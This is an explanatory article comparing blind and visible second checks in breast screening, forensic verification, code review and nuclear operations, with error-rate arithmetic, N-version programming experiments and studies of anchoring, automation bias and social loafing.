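# Blind second checks compared with second reviews that see the first decision

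## Two ways of checking a decision twice

Double checking means having a second person or computer program judge a case after another has already reached a decision. Hospitals, crime laboratories, nuclear plants and software companies all do it. In blind verification, the second checker works from the same material without knowing the first decision. In visible review, the second checker can see the first decision and sometimes the reasons for it.

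Breast screening shows the difference. A screening programme invites women who have no symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The usual examination produces four images, one from above and one from the side of each breast. Trained readers then decide whether each woman should come back for further tests, which is called a recall. Two readers per woman is standard in Europe, while one is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023), a study of a Scottish service.

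Suppose the first reader notices a faint thickening in the left breast and recommends recall. In a blind second check, the second reader doesn't see this recommendation. The English programme's software can mask it, showing only the word "Entered" in its place (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*). The second reader compares the four images with those from the woman's last visit, finds nothing that worries her and enters a normal result. Because the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration. A third reader or a small panel looks at the thickening, knowing that the first two readers judged it differently, and makes the decision.

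In the visible version, the second reader opens the same images and sees that her colleague wants to recall the woman because of the left breast, so she looks there first. She may see a real abnormality that she would otherwise have missed. Or the thickening may still look like ordinary tissue, but she is less sure than she would have been and goes along with the recall. Because the two readers agree, most services have no reason to arbitrate, and the woman gets a letter asking her to return. Cooper and colleagues found that second readers in the English data agreed with a recall more often when they could see it.

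The first reader may also miss a small cancer and enter a normal result. A blind second reader searches the images without knowing that result, while a reader who can see it may search less thoroughly. Visible review has an advantage when the first reader has spotted a cancer that is easy to overlook, because the second reader knows where to look and is less likely to dispute a correct call. Which arrangement is better for a given woman therefore depends on whether the first decision was right, which nobody knows at the time of the second reading.

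### Material, verdict and reasons

"Seeing the first decision" can mean several things, and it helps to separate what a second checker might have in front of them.

The raw material is whatever the first checker judged, such as the images, the fingerprints or the problem that a piece of software has to solve. Without it, a second checker can only judge whether the first checker's account is internally consistent. Raw material often comes with other people's observations. For example, England's NHS Breast Screening Programme tells services in its image-reading guidance (updated in March 2024) to pass on any symptoms that a woman reports or that the mammographer, who takes the images, notices. This information is clinically useful, but it also steers both readers towards the same spot.

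The verdict is only the conclusion, such as recall or no recall, match or no match, approve or reject. It contains nothing a second checker can test, but it often comes with the first checker's name. Second readers in the Scottish service could look up the first reader's identity along with the opinion, and a senior colleague's verdict provides different information from a trainee's verdict.

The reasons are the features or arguments that led to the verdict. They give the second checker something to examine and perhaps refute, and they can point to a spot that the second checker would have missed. They also supply an interpretation before the second checker has formed one. Sharing the reasons sometimes reveals the verdict too. Readers in England who recommend further assessment must record why, and all the readers share that entry, so anyone who reads a reason for recall knows that somebody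 wanted a recall. A fingerprint examiner, however, could pass on a print with the ridge details marked but not the conclusion.

A blind checker is blind to a particular earlier judgement and may know others. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) studied a Dutch region in which neither radiologist knew the other's opinion, but both could see whether the mammographer would have recalled the woman. In an earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), the radiologists did not know the radiographers' opinions, but the second radiologist could see what the first had decided.

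### Three settings

In breast cancer screening, double checking is called double reading. Each reader handles thousands of mammograms a year, very few of which show cancer, and the decision is mostly yes or no. Programmes differ in what the second reader sees and in what happens after the two readings. Some recall a woman if either reader wants it, some have the two readers talk until they agree, and some send disagreements to arbitration. *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2020) sorts the research by the exact version of double reading, because a finding from a programme that recalls a woman if either reader wants it may not hold in one that uses arbitration.

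A forensic examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, such as a partial fingerprint or the scratches on a fired bullet, with a sample from a known finger or gun. The examiner concludes that the two came from the same source, that they did not, or that the evidence is inconclusive. A second examiner then checks the conclusion, a step laboratories call verification. Forensic comparison involves fewer cases than screening, and each takes longer. A false match can help convict an innocent person.

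Code review differs from the other two cases more than it first appears to. A programmer proposes a change to shared software, and a colleague reads it before it goes in. The change is already one person's solution to a bug report or feature request, so the reviewer cannot be blind to that first decision. A fully blind check would need a second programmer to solve the same problem from the original report or request alone, which would take roughly as much work as the first solution. A team can still withhold the information around the change, such as the author's explanation, earlier reviewers' comments or warnings from an automated tool. Two reviewers who don't see each other's comments are blind to each other's judgments, but both still see the author's solution.

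### Counting what a check finds

The same few measures apply in all three settings, and numbers from the Dutch region that Coolen and colleagues studied can illustrate them. Radiologists there read the mammograms of 99,013 women between July 2013 and January 2015. The researchers followed the women for about two years and traced the interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening.

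| | Cancer found by next screening | No cancer found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 704 | 2,858 | 3,562 |
| Not recalled | 162 | 95,289 | 95,451 |
| Total | 866 | 98,147 | 99,013 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a process finds. Here it is 704 out of 866, or 81%. A false alarm is a positive call on a negative case. This programme raised false alarms for 2,858 women, or 2.9% of those without cancer. Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are correct. Here it is 704 out of 3,562, or 19.8%.

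The programme wrongly recalled fewer than three in every hundred healthy women, yet four recalls in five were mistaken because cancer was rare. For every woman with cancer in this group there were about 113 without, so even a low false-alarm rate among the healthy produced more recalls than a high detection rate among the sick. Adding a second checker to any search for something rare raises the same problem. If either checker can trigger a recall, the second can only add positive calls, some right and many wrong. Arbitration removes some of the wrong ones, but it cannot find a cancer that neither reader marked.

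Duijm and colleagues point out that a considerable share of interval cancers in a two-yearly programme arise between one screening and the next. Some of the 162 women in the lower left of the table may therefore have had no visible cancer when they were screened, so the 81% sensitivity reflects the programme more than the readers' ability to detect cancer.

In forensic work a positive call is a declared match, and in code review it is a defect the reviewer reports. Computer scientists use "recall" to mean sensitivity, but below it means calling a person back for tests, as it does in screening.

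### Two kinds of undue influence

Anchoring happens when an answer someone has already seen pulls their later judgement towards it, whether the answer came from a person or a machine. Even a checker who studies the evidence at length can end up closer to the first answer than the evidence alone would have led them. Radiologists call one version of this "alliterative error", a term that Cooper and colleagues trace to a monograph by Smith on mistakes in radiology. Smith described how one reader overlooks an abnormality, or makes too much of a harmless one, and the next reader reads that report first and repeats the mistake.

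Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output with too little checking. A reader who trusts a detection program may glance at the places it marks and skip the rest, taking the absence of a mark as a reason not to look. When an algorithm makes the first decision, automation bias overlaps with anchoring on that decision, and experiments often cannot tell them apart because both lead people to agree with a wrong answer. De Vries and colleagues cite an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which a wrong AI opinion swayed mammography readers at every level of experience, the least experienced most.

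### What people mean by "independent"

Almost everyone who writes about second checks calls theirs independent, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Duijm and colleagues divide double reading into "blinded" and "independent or non-blinded". Nine years later, Coolen and colleagues also used "independent" to mean non-blinded. In both cases the word most likely meant only that each reader gave their own opinion. The NHS Breast Screening Programme uses it in the opposite sense, describing its blind setting as the one that lets the second reader report independently.

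English researchers have used "independent" for a mixture of blind and non-blind second readings. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues wrote in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, their report of a large English trial, that two readers "independently evaluate" each mammogram. Cooper and colleagues, working with data from the same trial, also wrote that two readers assessed the images independently, but they counted the second reader as blind for 382,490 of 1,119,191 women (34.2%).

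The label "blind" may not show whether the second reader knew the first result. English services must use two readers, but each service may choose whether the second reads blind. Even when the second does, the NHS Breast Screening Programme acknowledges that paperwork can reveal the first result, though Cooper and colleagues think readers would rarely look for it because they work so fast. The second readers whom Duijm and colleagues studied could see the first opinion but tried not to look until they had made up their minds, and the researchers conceded that it might have influenced them anyway. In the Scottish service, the second reader began blind and could choose to look. The records did not show who had looked, so de Vries and colleagues had to infer the influence from patterns of agreement.

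The sense of independence that matters for catching mistakes is stricter. A second checker has error-catching independence if they are no more likely to be wrong when the first decision is wrong than when it is right. Blind verification removes one reason they might be, the influence of the first answer, but leaves the others. For example, two readers who cannot see each other's opinions may make a shared error, both missing the same tumour because dense tissue hides it or because they learned the same habits from the same teacher.

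### Independent and concurrent verification in operating safety

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) was written for the contractors who operate the department's nuclear and other sites, and it covers tasks such as setting a valve. The guide defines a check as independent if the verifier is not influenced by having observed or taken part in the task. The department advises separating the verifier from the person who does the task by time and distance.

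In its example, a verifier stands beside an operator and watches the operator read the procedure, check the label, turn the valve and tick off the item. The verifier naturally assumes that all is well, but the operator may have misread the procedure or the label, or turned the wrong valve. A verifier who stayed away and later went through the procedure from the start, reading each label, would probably find the mistake.

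Some tasks cannot wait for a separate check afterward. A valve that must sit partly open may need somebody to watch as the operator sets it. Fitting a jumper, a temporary wire that bypasses part of a circuit, in the wrong place could shut down critical equipment at once. For such tasks the department prescribes "concurrent dual verification". The operator and the verifier each identify the component separately before they confer. Once they agree on what to do, the operator acts while the verifier watches. After the first step, the verifier is less independent than in a later check, but has a chance to stop an error before it does harm.

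The department's argument for separate checking is that two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. It gives no error rates to support this, and the argument fails when the mistake comes from something both operators rely on, such as a wrong label or a faulty procedure. The department accepts that verification is not worth the effort for some equipment. It prefers other evidence, such as a reliable remote indicator, where a verifier would receive a significant dose of radiation.

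The plant categories do not match blind and visible checks of a judgement exactly. A verifier at a valve knows the expected position from the checklist, however long after the operator they arrive, but a second reader of a mammogram has no checklist with the right answer. A visible reviewer usually sees the first decision once it is complete, whereas a concurrent verifier is present while the operator can still change course.

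## How many errors a second check catches

The U.S. Department of Energy argues for separate verification on the grounds that two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. This argument depends on multiplying two error rates. If the first decision is wrong with probability p1, and the second checker misses a wrong decision with probability p2, then errors get past both in a share p1 × p2 of cases, provided the two are independent. For example, in 1,000 cases with 50 wrong first decisions (p1 = 0.05), a blind second checker who misses one error in five (p2 = 0.2) lets 10 of the 50 through and disputes the other 40.

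This count assumes that whoever settles a dispute gets it right. It also leaves out the correct decisions that the second checker disputes by mistake.

### Adding a visible answer

Now suppose the second checker can see the first answer and simply adopts it on a share *a* of cases, judging the rest exactly as a blind checker would. An adopted error always gets through, so the share of cases on which an error survives becomes

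p1 × [a + (1 − a) × p2].

With a = 0.5, the checker accepts 25 of the 50 errors without examining them and misses 5 of the other 25. The checker therefore misses 30 errors in total instead of 10, despite being equally skilled.

Few checkers copy the first answer in some cases and judge the rest independently. A checker may instead examine every case and lean slightly towards the first answer each time. The formula still works as a summary if *a* is the share of errors that the checker would have caught without seeing the first answer but misses because of it.

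Nuclear safety analysts have used the same formula for over forty years in the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which estimates how likely an operator is to fail at a task after failing at the one before. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that THERP's five levels of dependence are all versions of a + (1 − a) × p2, with *a* set at 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. At those settings, the second check would miss 10, 12, about 16, 30 and 50 of the 50 errors above.

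The handbook gave no documented basis for these values and recommended revising them as data came in. Yang and Park instead solve the equation for *a*. Using their method to study checking would require a test with planted errors. If reviewers who see the first decision miss 60% of the planted errors and blind checkers miss 20%, then *a* is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.5. Yang and Park's own estimates of *a*, for eight pairs of actions by student operators on a reactor simulator, range from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, and the estimates describe one person's successive tasks, so they are weak evidence about checkers.

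Visible review can also lower p2, because the first checker's reasons may help the second checker judge the cases they do examine. But if the second checker adopts the first answer 10% of the time (*a* = 0.1), p2 has to fall from 0.2 to about 0.11 to match the blind check. Once *a* passes 0.2, no improvement in p2 is enough, because the second checker adopts more errors than a blind checker would miss.

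Adopting the first answer helps when that answer is right. If a blind checker wrongly disputed 5% of the 950 correct decisions, that would be about 48 needless disputes. A checker who saw the first decision and adopted it in half of those cases (a = 0.5) would raise about 24.

### Cases that are hard for both checkers

Blinding sets *a* to zero but doesn't remove the shared errors that come from hard cases. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases are hard and 800 are easy, and 40 of the 50 wrong first decisions are on hard cases. Suppose also that a blind second checker catches 60% of errors on hard cases and 95% on easy ones. On average, the checker misses 16 of the 40 errors on hard cases and 0.5 of the 10 on easy ones, for a total of 16.5.

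The second checker is wrong on 12% of all 1,000 cases, which would suggest only 6 misses among the first checker's 50 mistakes. The actual number is much higher because those mistakes are concentrated on the cases where the second checker is weakest.

To write this down, let p1(x) and p2(x) be the chances that each checker gets a particular case x wrong, and let E mean the average over all cases. Even if the two judge every single case separately, the share that both get wrong is

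E[p1(x) × p2(x)] = E[p1] × E[p2] + Cov(p1, p2).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the two checkers tend to struggle on the same cases, and negative when one is strong where the other is weak. In the example the first term is 0.05 × 0.12, or 6 cases in 1,000, and the covariance adds another 10.5. Three second checkers with the same overall error rate of 12% can therefore be worth very different amounts:

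| Second checker | Error rate on the 200 cases hard for the first | Error rate on the other 800 | First errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggles on the same cases | 40% | 5% | 16.5 |
| Equally good on every case | 12% | 12% | 6 |
| Strong where the first is weak | 5% | 13.75% | 3.4 |

Blinding also helps less when both reviewers find the same cases difficult. If the checker in the top row could see the first answer and adopted it half the time, they would miss about 33 errors, twice as many as in the blind check. In the simple example with p2 = 0.2, seeing the first answer tripled the number of missed errors.

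The idea comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and a vote selects the majority output. Engineers borrowed the scheme from hardware, where three copies of a part rarely wear out at the same moment. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked what happens when the versions share design mistakes. For each possible input, they defined the intensity as the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on it.

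Eckhardt and Lee's versions all come from one population, so p1(x) and p2(x) are the same function and their covariance is a variance. A variance is never negative, so the versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

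Two coins can both land tails more often than independence would predict, even if neither affects the other. In this example, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, each lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability 0.26, slightly above the 0.25 that independence would give.

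The gap grows when errors are rare and bunched together. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programmers, so they assumed a plausible distribution of failures. On almost 99% of inputs no program fails, and on each of the rest between 1% and 10% of programs do. The average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, but two programs fail together roughly 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote would need seventeen programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

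If more than half the population of versions would fail on some input, adding versions to a panel makes its majority more likely to be wrong. The same would hold for adding readers or examiners when most of them would misjudge a case.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the experiment needed to test Eckhardt and Lee's argument. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they reported that earlier studies had either assumed independence or had not set out to test it. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same requirements for a small anti-missile program that had to read simulated radar points, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, were told not to discuss the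 project, and could consult any reference books.

Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that no shared test would filter out common faults. Twenty-seven programs passed. The researchers ran them on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

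Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 inputs with two or more failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence by about 100 standard deviations.

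Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them, although it failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall. Based on that overall rate, a team using program 20 to check program 8 would have expected it to fail on none of those 323 inputs, or perhaps one.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases once a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Neither mistake came from an unclear specification. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove individual mistakes and leave those that come from a common misunderstanding. If so, shared errors would make up a larger proportion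 of the errors left in a program or decision after one good check.

Two programs that fail on the same input may still produce different wrong outputs, and comparing the outputs would then reveal an error. When two checkers both get a yes-or-no judgement wrong, they have given the same answer, so comparing their answers cannot reveal the error.

The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the method's originators, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the work a classroom exercise without a proper development process and argued that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. They also cited their own six-program study, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

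Knight and Leveson answered that the six-program study had not tested for independence, because it counted identical faults, and different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and fixed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Their most persuasive evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 programs, built by a method close to the critics' own, which also found that failures were not independent. This is Knight and Leveson's account, and the disagreement continued. Cai, Vouk and Lyu, who was one of the critics, still called fault correlation a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

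Using separate versions reduced failures in the 1986 data. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while three programs voting together failed on 0.004%, about one-seventeenth as often. Knight and Leveson objected to claims of extreme reliability that engineers had calculated by assuming that the programs fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Of a million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the AI system or the programming language did not remove the overlap. Many of the programs drew the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

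Majority votes by three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong support for the method. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because a single bad program produced 10,469 failures, more than half the total, while the other 47 averaged only about 173 each. Voting easily removes one program's failures when the other two are right, but it can't remove a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst trio still failed on 419 inputs.

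### What agreement is worth as evidence

Some engineers proposed testing critical software by running two versions and treating any output they agreed on as correct. Laboratories similarly rely on agreement when a second examiner confirms a match. How much the second opinion adds can be calculated from the error rates.

Suppose an examiner declares a match for 90% of pairs that come from the same source and 5% of pairs that don't. (These are round numbers for illustration, not measured rates.) A declared match is then 18 times more probable if the pair shares a source than if it doesn't (0.90 / 0.05). This number is called the likelihood ratio. A second match, declared by an independent examiner with the same rates, multiplies the ratio by 18 again, to 324.

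If the second examiner sees the first result and adopts it half the time, they will confirm a true match with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The second opinion therefore multiplies the evidence by only 0.95 / 0.525, or about 1.8, raising the total from 18 for one independent examiner to about 33.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 comparisons, 100 are true matches. The first examiner declares 90 true matches and 495 false ones, so a match declared by the first examiner alone is right about 15% of the time. An independent second examiner confirms 81 of the true matches and about 25 of the false ones, so a match that both declare is right 77% of the time. If the second examiner can see the first result and adopts it half the time, the second examiner confirms about 86 true matches and 260 false ones, and a match that both declare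 is right 25% of the time.

Blind examiners can also make the same errors, because the same prints are hard for both. If most false matches involve prints that look alike, a second examiner may be fooled by half of them without knowing the first one's decision. The second opinion then multiplies the evidence by 0.9 / 0.5, again 1.8. So a laboratory that wants to calculate how much evidence two agreeing examiners provide needs to know how often the second confirms the first's false matches, which can't be worked out from their separate error rates.

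Disagreement keeps its value better than agreement when the second examiner has seen the first decision. In this simple model, a second examiner who rejects the first match must have actually judged the case, so the rejection is as informative as a blind examiner's, though it happens half as often.

### Acting on either answer or on both

A service that gets two answers can act if either checker makes a positive call, or only if both do. With the same rates as before, two independent checkers who can each trigger action find 99% of the true cases (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), but they raise false alarms on 9.75% of the rest. If both must make a positive call, they find 81% of the true cases (0.9 × 0.9), and false alarms drop to 0.25%. The table applies the rules to 10,000 cases, 100 of them true, and adds the version in which the second checker sees the first answer and adopts it half the time.

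| Rule | True cases found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Either of two, blind | 99 | 965 | 9% |
| Either of two, visible | 94.5 | 730 | 11% |
| Both of two, blind | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Both of two, visible | 85.5 | 260 | 25% |

Under either rule, a second reviewer who sees the first decision brings the results closer to those of one checker alone than a blind second checker does. When either checker can trigger action, the reviewer who sees the first decision adds fewer true cases than a blind checker, but also fewer false alarms. When both must agree, that reviewer adds a few true cases compared with a blind checker, but more than ten times as many false alarms.

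The best rule depends on which mistake does more damage. A screening programme mainly concerned with missed cancers will want to count a case as positive if either reader does, while a crime laboratory has good reason to require both examiners to agree on a match. Neither rule removes shared errors. A false match that would fool any examiner still gets through when both must agree.

Arbitration avoids the need to set a rule for disagreements in advance, but it adds work. In the example, two blind checkers disagree on about 960 of the 10,000 cases, compared with about 480 when the second checker sees the first decision. Of the 960, only 18 are true cases that one checker found and the other missed.

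## What seeing the first answer does to the second checker

The share *a* in the formula above combines several influences. Seeing the first answer can change how much evidence a second checker wants before saying yes, where and how hard they look, and how far they trust a colleague's judgement over their own. Hiding the answer helps with only some of these, because a checker who knows a colleague has already looked can relax without learning what the colleague decided.

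### How much evidence is enough

Psychologists describe yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence with signal detection theory. It treats a checker's ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from their criterion, the amount of evidence they need to say yes. For example, a mammogram reader's impression of how suspicious each woman's images look could be scored so that healthy women average 0 and women with cancer average 2. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Because the two curves overlap, every criterion produces some mistakes.

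| Reader recalls from a score of | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% |

Suppose the reader normally recalls from 1.5. If she sees that a colleague wants a recall, she might accept 1.0, and after a colleague's normal result she might hold out for 2.0. Her skill is the same throughout, and she recalls a woman who scores 4 whatever her colleague thought. But she now confirms 16% of the first reader's mistaken recalls, up from 7%, and finds only half of the cancers the first reader missed, down from 69%. (These figures assume that the first reader's mistakes are no harder than other cases.)

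If a visible answer works this way, second opinions should move towards it in both directions, mostly on borderline cases.

### Pathologists shown an earlier diagnosis

In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial to test whether seeing an earlier diagnosis shifts a doctor's own. The 149 participants were dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease from tissue under a microscope. Each was randomly assigned one set of 18 biopsies from a total of 90. The biopsies were of melanocytic lesions, growths of pigment cells that range from ordinary moles to melanoma. The doctors' diagnoses fell into five classes, from benign (class I) to the more advanced invasive melanomas (class V).

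In the first phase, the doctors diagnosed their cases without any information about earlier opinions. At least twelve months later, they diagnosed the same slides again without being told that the slides were repeats, according to the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*. For a random subset of cases, they saw a genuine diagnosis from another dermatopathologist, randomly assigned to be either more or less severe than their own first diagnosis. For the other cases, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available.

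The trial needed this comparison because pathologists often disagree with their own earlier readings. In an earlier test by Elmore and other colleagues, 187 general pathologists reading such lesions matched their own previous reading 67% of the time and one another's 55% of the time, according to *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*.

Doctors who saw a more severe diagnosis raised their own 1.52 times as often as doctors who saw none (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). Doctors who saw a less severe one lowered theirs 1.38 times as often (1.19 to 1.59). For example, if doctors raised 20 in every 100 diagnoses without seeing another opinion, they would raise about 30 in every 100 after seeing a more severe one.

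Another opinion also influenced doctors whose first diagnosis was correct. The Hospitalist (2022), a medical news outlet, reported that a more severe opinion made doctors 1.96 times as likely to raise a diagnosis that was initially correct and 1.46 times as likely to raise one that was initially incorrect. The corresponding figures for lowering a diagnosis were 1.37 and 1.32.

Before the trial, 31% of the doctors had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them. These doctors lowered their diagnoses about as readily as the other doctors did. They were somewhat less likely to raise them (1.29 times the comparison rate, against 1.64 for doctors who reported some influence), but that difference could be due to chance.

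All participants knew that another physician had already reviewed every case, so any drop in effort from sharing responsibility affected both conditions alike. The difference between the conditions therefore comes from seeing the first diagnosis. The results don't show whether the doctors changed their criterion or trusted the other doctor over their own reading of the slide, since either would produce the same pattern.

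The study also doesn't measure whether second opinions get better or worse overall. The doctors saw only diagnoses that conflicted with their first reading, whereas in ordinary practice many earlier diagnoses would have matched it. Kathleen Kerr, the senior author, suspects that the effect was large because these biopsies are so hard to diagnose. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) lists reasons the researchers gave for why the study might have underestimated the effect. Some doctors may have kept notes from the first phase, and highly trained specialists in a test may resist suggestion better than doctors at work.

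### What the first checker marked

As with the detection programs mentioned earlier, a first checker's marks may lead the second checker to neglect whatever is unmarked.

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a team at the Technische Universität Berlin tested this by having 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered. One group worked alone. The other group believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks, supposedly the robot's, around the defects. The robot had inspected nothing, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves.

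Every defect in the first 240 pictures was marked. In the last 80, five of the 24 defects had no mark. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

Estimating *a* requires a planted-error test like this one. Checkers without the robot's marks missed about 15% of the planted defects and checkers with them missed 34%, so *a* is (0.34 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or roughly 0.22. By this measure, the marks made checkers miss more than a fifth of the defects they would otherwise have caught.

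Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, took about the same time, and said they had worked hard. The researchers suggest that the students who checked after the robot kept moving the square but took in less of what it showed. They cite a 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people using an automated aid opened the information that would have revealed its error, missed the error, and did not know afterwards what the information had been. If attention can lapse this way, a log of how long a reviewer spent on a case, or how much of it they opened, is weak evidence of the quality of the review.

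The evidence is weak, though. The difference is significant only in a one-sided test; a two-sided test on the same statistic gives a p-value of about 0.07. The formal comparison of time and area covered only the first three blocks of pictures, and the planted misses were in the fourth. The students who checked after the robot had both its marks and a partner, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from the marks alone. The same problem arises when radiologists are given wrong AI suggestions.

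### When someone else is also checking

People often put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Karau and Williams (1993) reviewed the research and found more loafing when nobody can identify individual contributions, when a co-worker performs well and when members' contributions duplicate one another. Most second checks meet at least the last two conditions.

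Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), put 36 people in a simulated chemical plant control room. Among other duties, they supervised an automated system through 144 decisions and could check each one by opening two readings. Half believed that they alone were responsible. The others learned that the person at the next workstation was supervising the same system and only the pair's joint result would count. Partition walls kept the partners from seeing each other's work.

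People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125 different decisions, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. If both partners had kept up the solo rate and skipped decisions at random, they would have covered about 137. The automated system never failed during the experiment, so the researchers did not measure how many errors the checking would have caught.

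In the two experiments of Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants who shared the monitoring and expected feedback only on the team's result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their pairs did no better than one person. Participants who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

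No participant in either experiment saw a partner's answer. The loss came from knowing that a partner existed, so blind verification would not prevent it. A blind second reader who knows that a colleague has read the same mammograms has the same excuse to make less effort. Individual feedback worked in the laboratory, and a service can provide it only if it records each checker's decision separately.

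According to Cymek and colleagues, the political scientist Scott Sagan calculated in 2004 that if each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but a large enough crew does worse.

### Whose answer it was

How much a first answer influences the second checker may also depend on who gave it. If the first checker is a senior colleague, has a specialist qualification or has a long run of correct answers, the second checker has a reason to discount their own doubts.

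Second checkers do seem to check less once they have learned that the first checker is reliable. *Lean back or lean in?* builds on an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who found that the first made almost no mistakes checked less and less over time. They then missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. A better first checker leaves fewer errors, so the second checker gets less practice at finding them.

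That experiment does not separate trust in the first checker from loafing. To isolate the effect of the first checker's seniority, researchers would have to show every second checker the same verdict, but attribute it to a junior colleague for some and a senior one for others. The dermatopathology trial did not do this, since every earlier diagnosis came from a board-certified or fellowship-trained specialist. Screening records show who read first and who read second, so they allow a rougher comparison between senior and junior readers.

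Trust in a pathologist's qualifications is partly justified. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compares single readings by general pathologists and dermatopathology specialists. General pathologists misclassified the earliest invasive melanomas 66% of the time, compared with 44% for specialists. For more advanced melanomas, the rates were 29% and 26%, so specialist qualifications justified little extra deference in those cases.

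### The case for following a competent colleague

A second checker who ignores a good colleague's opinion throws away evidence. Suppose a pathologist examines a lesion and puts the chance that it is malignant at 40%. She then learns that a colleague called it malignant, which she knows he does for 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones. His opinion is therefore four times as likely if the lesion is malignant as if it is benign. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies her odds of 40 to 60 by four, giving 160 to 60. That is a 73% chance of malignancy, so she ought to change her answer.

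On this view, the doctors in the dermatopathology trial may have been behaving sensibly when they moved towards a specialist's diagnosis. Some of them switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but anyone who takes fallible advice will sometimes do that. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, also warned in The Hospitalist that the first report may contain information critical to the second doctor.

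The argument holds only if the pathologist has the numbers right. If her colleague's rates on lesions this difficult are closer to 55% and 45%, the chance of malignancy rises only to 45% and she should keep her answer. The argument also assumes that the two do not share errors, since his agreement adds almost nothing if the same misleading patch of cells fooled them both. Finally, she must have reached her 40% estimate without knowing his diagnosis. If she saw it before she looked at the slide, it may already have shaped her estimate, and updating on it would count his opinion twice. This is why researchers also vary whether people judge before or after they see another answer.

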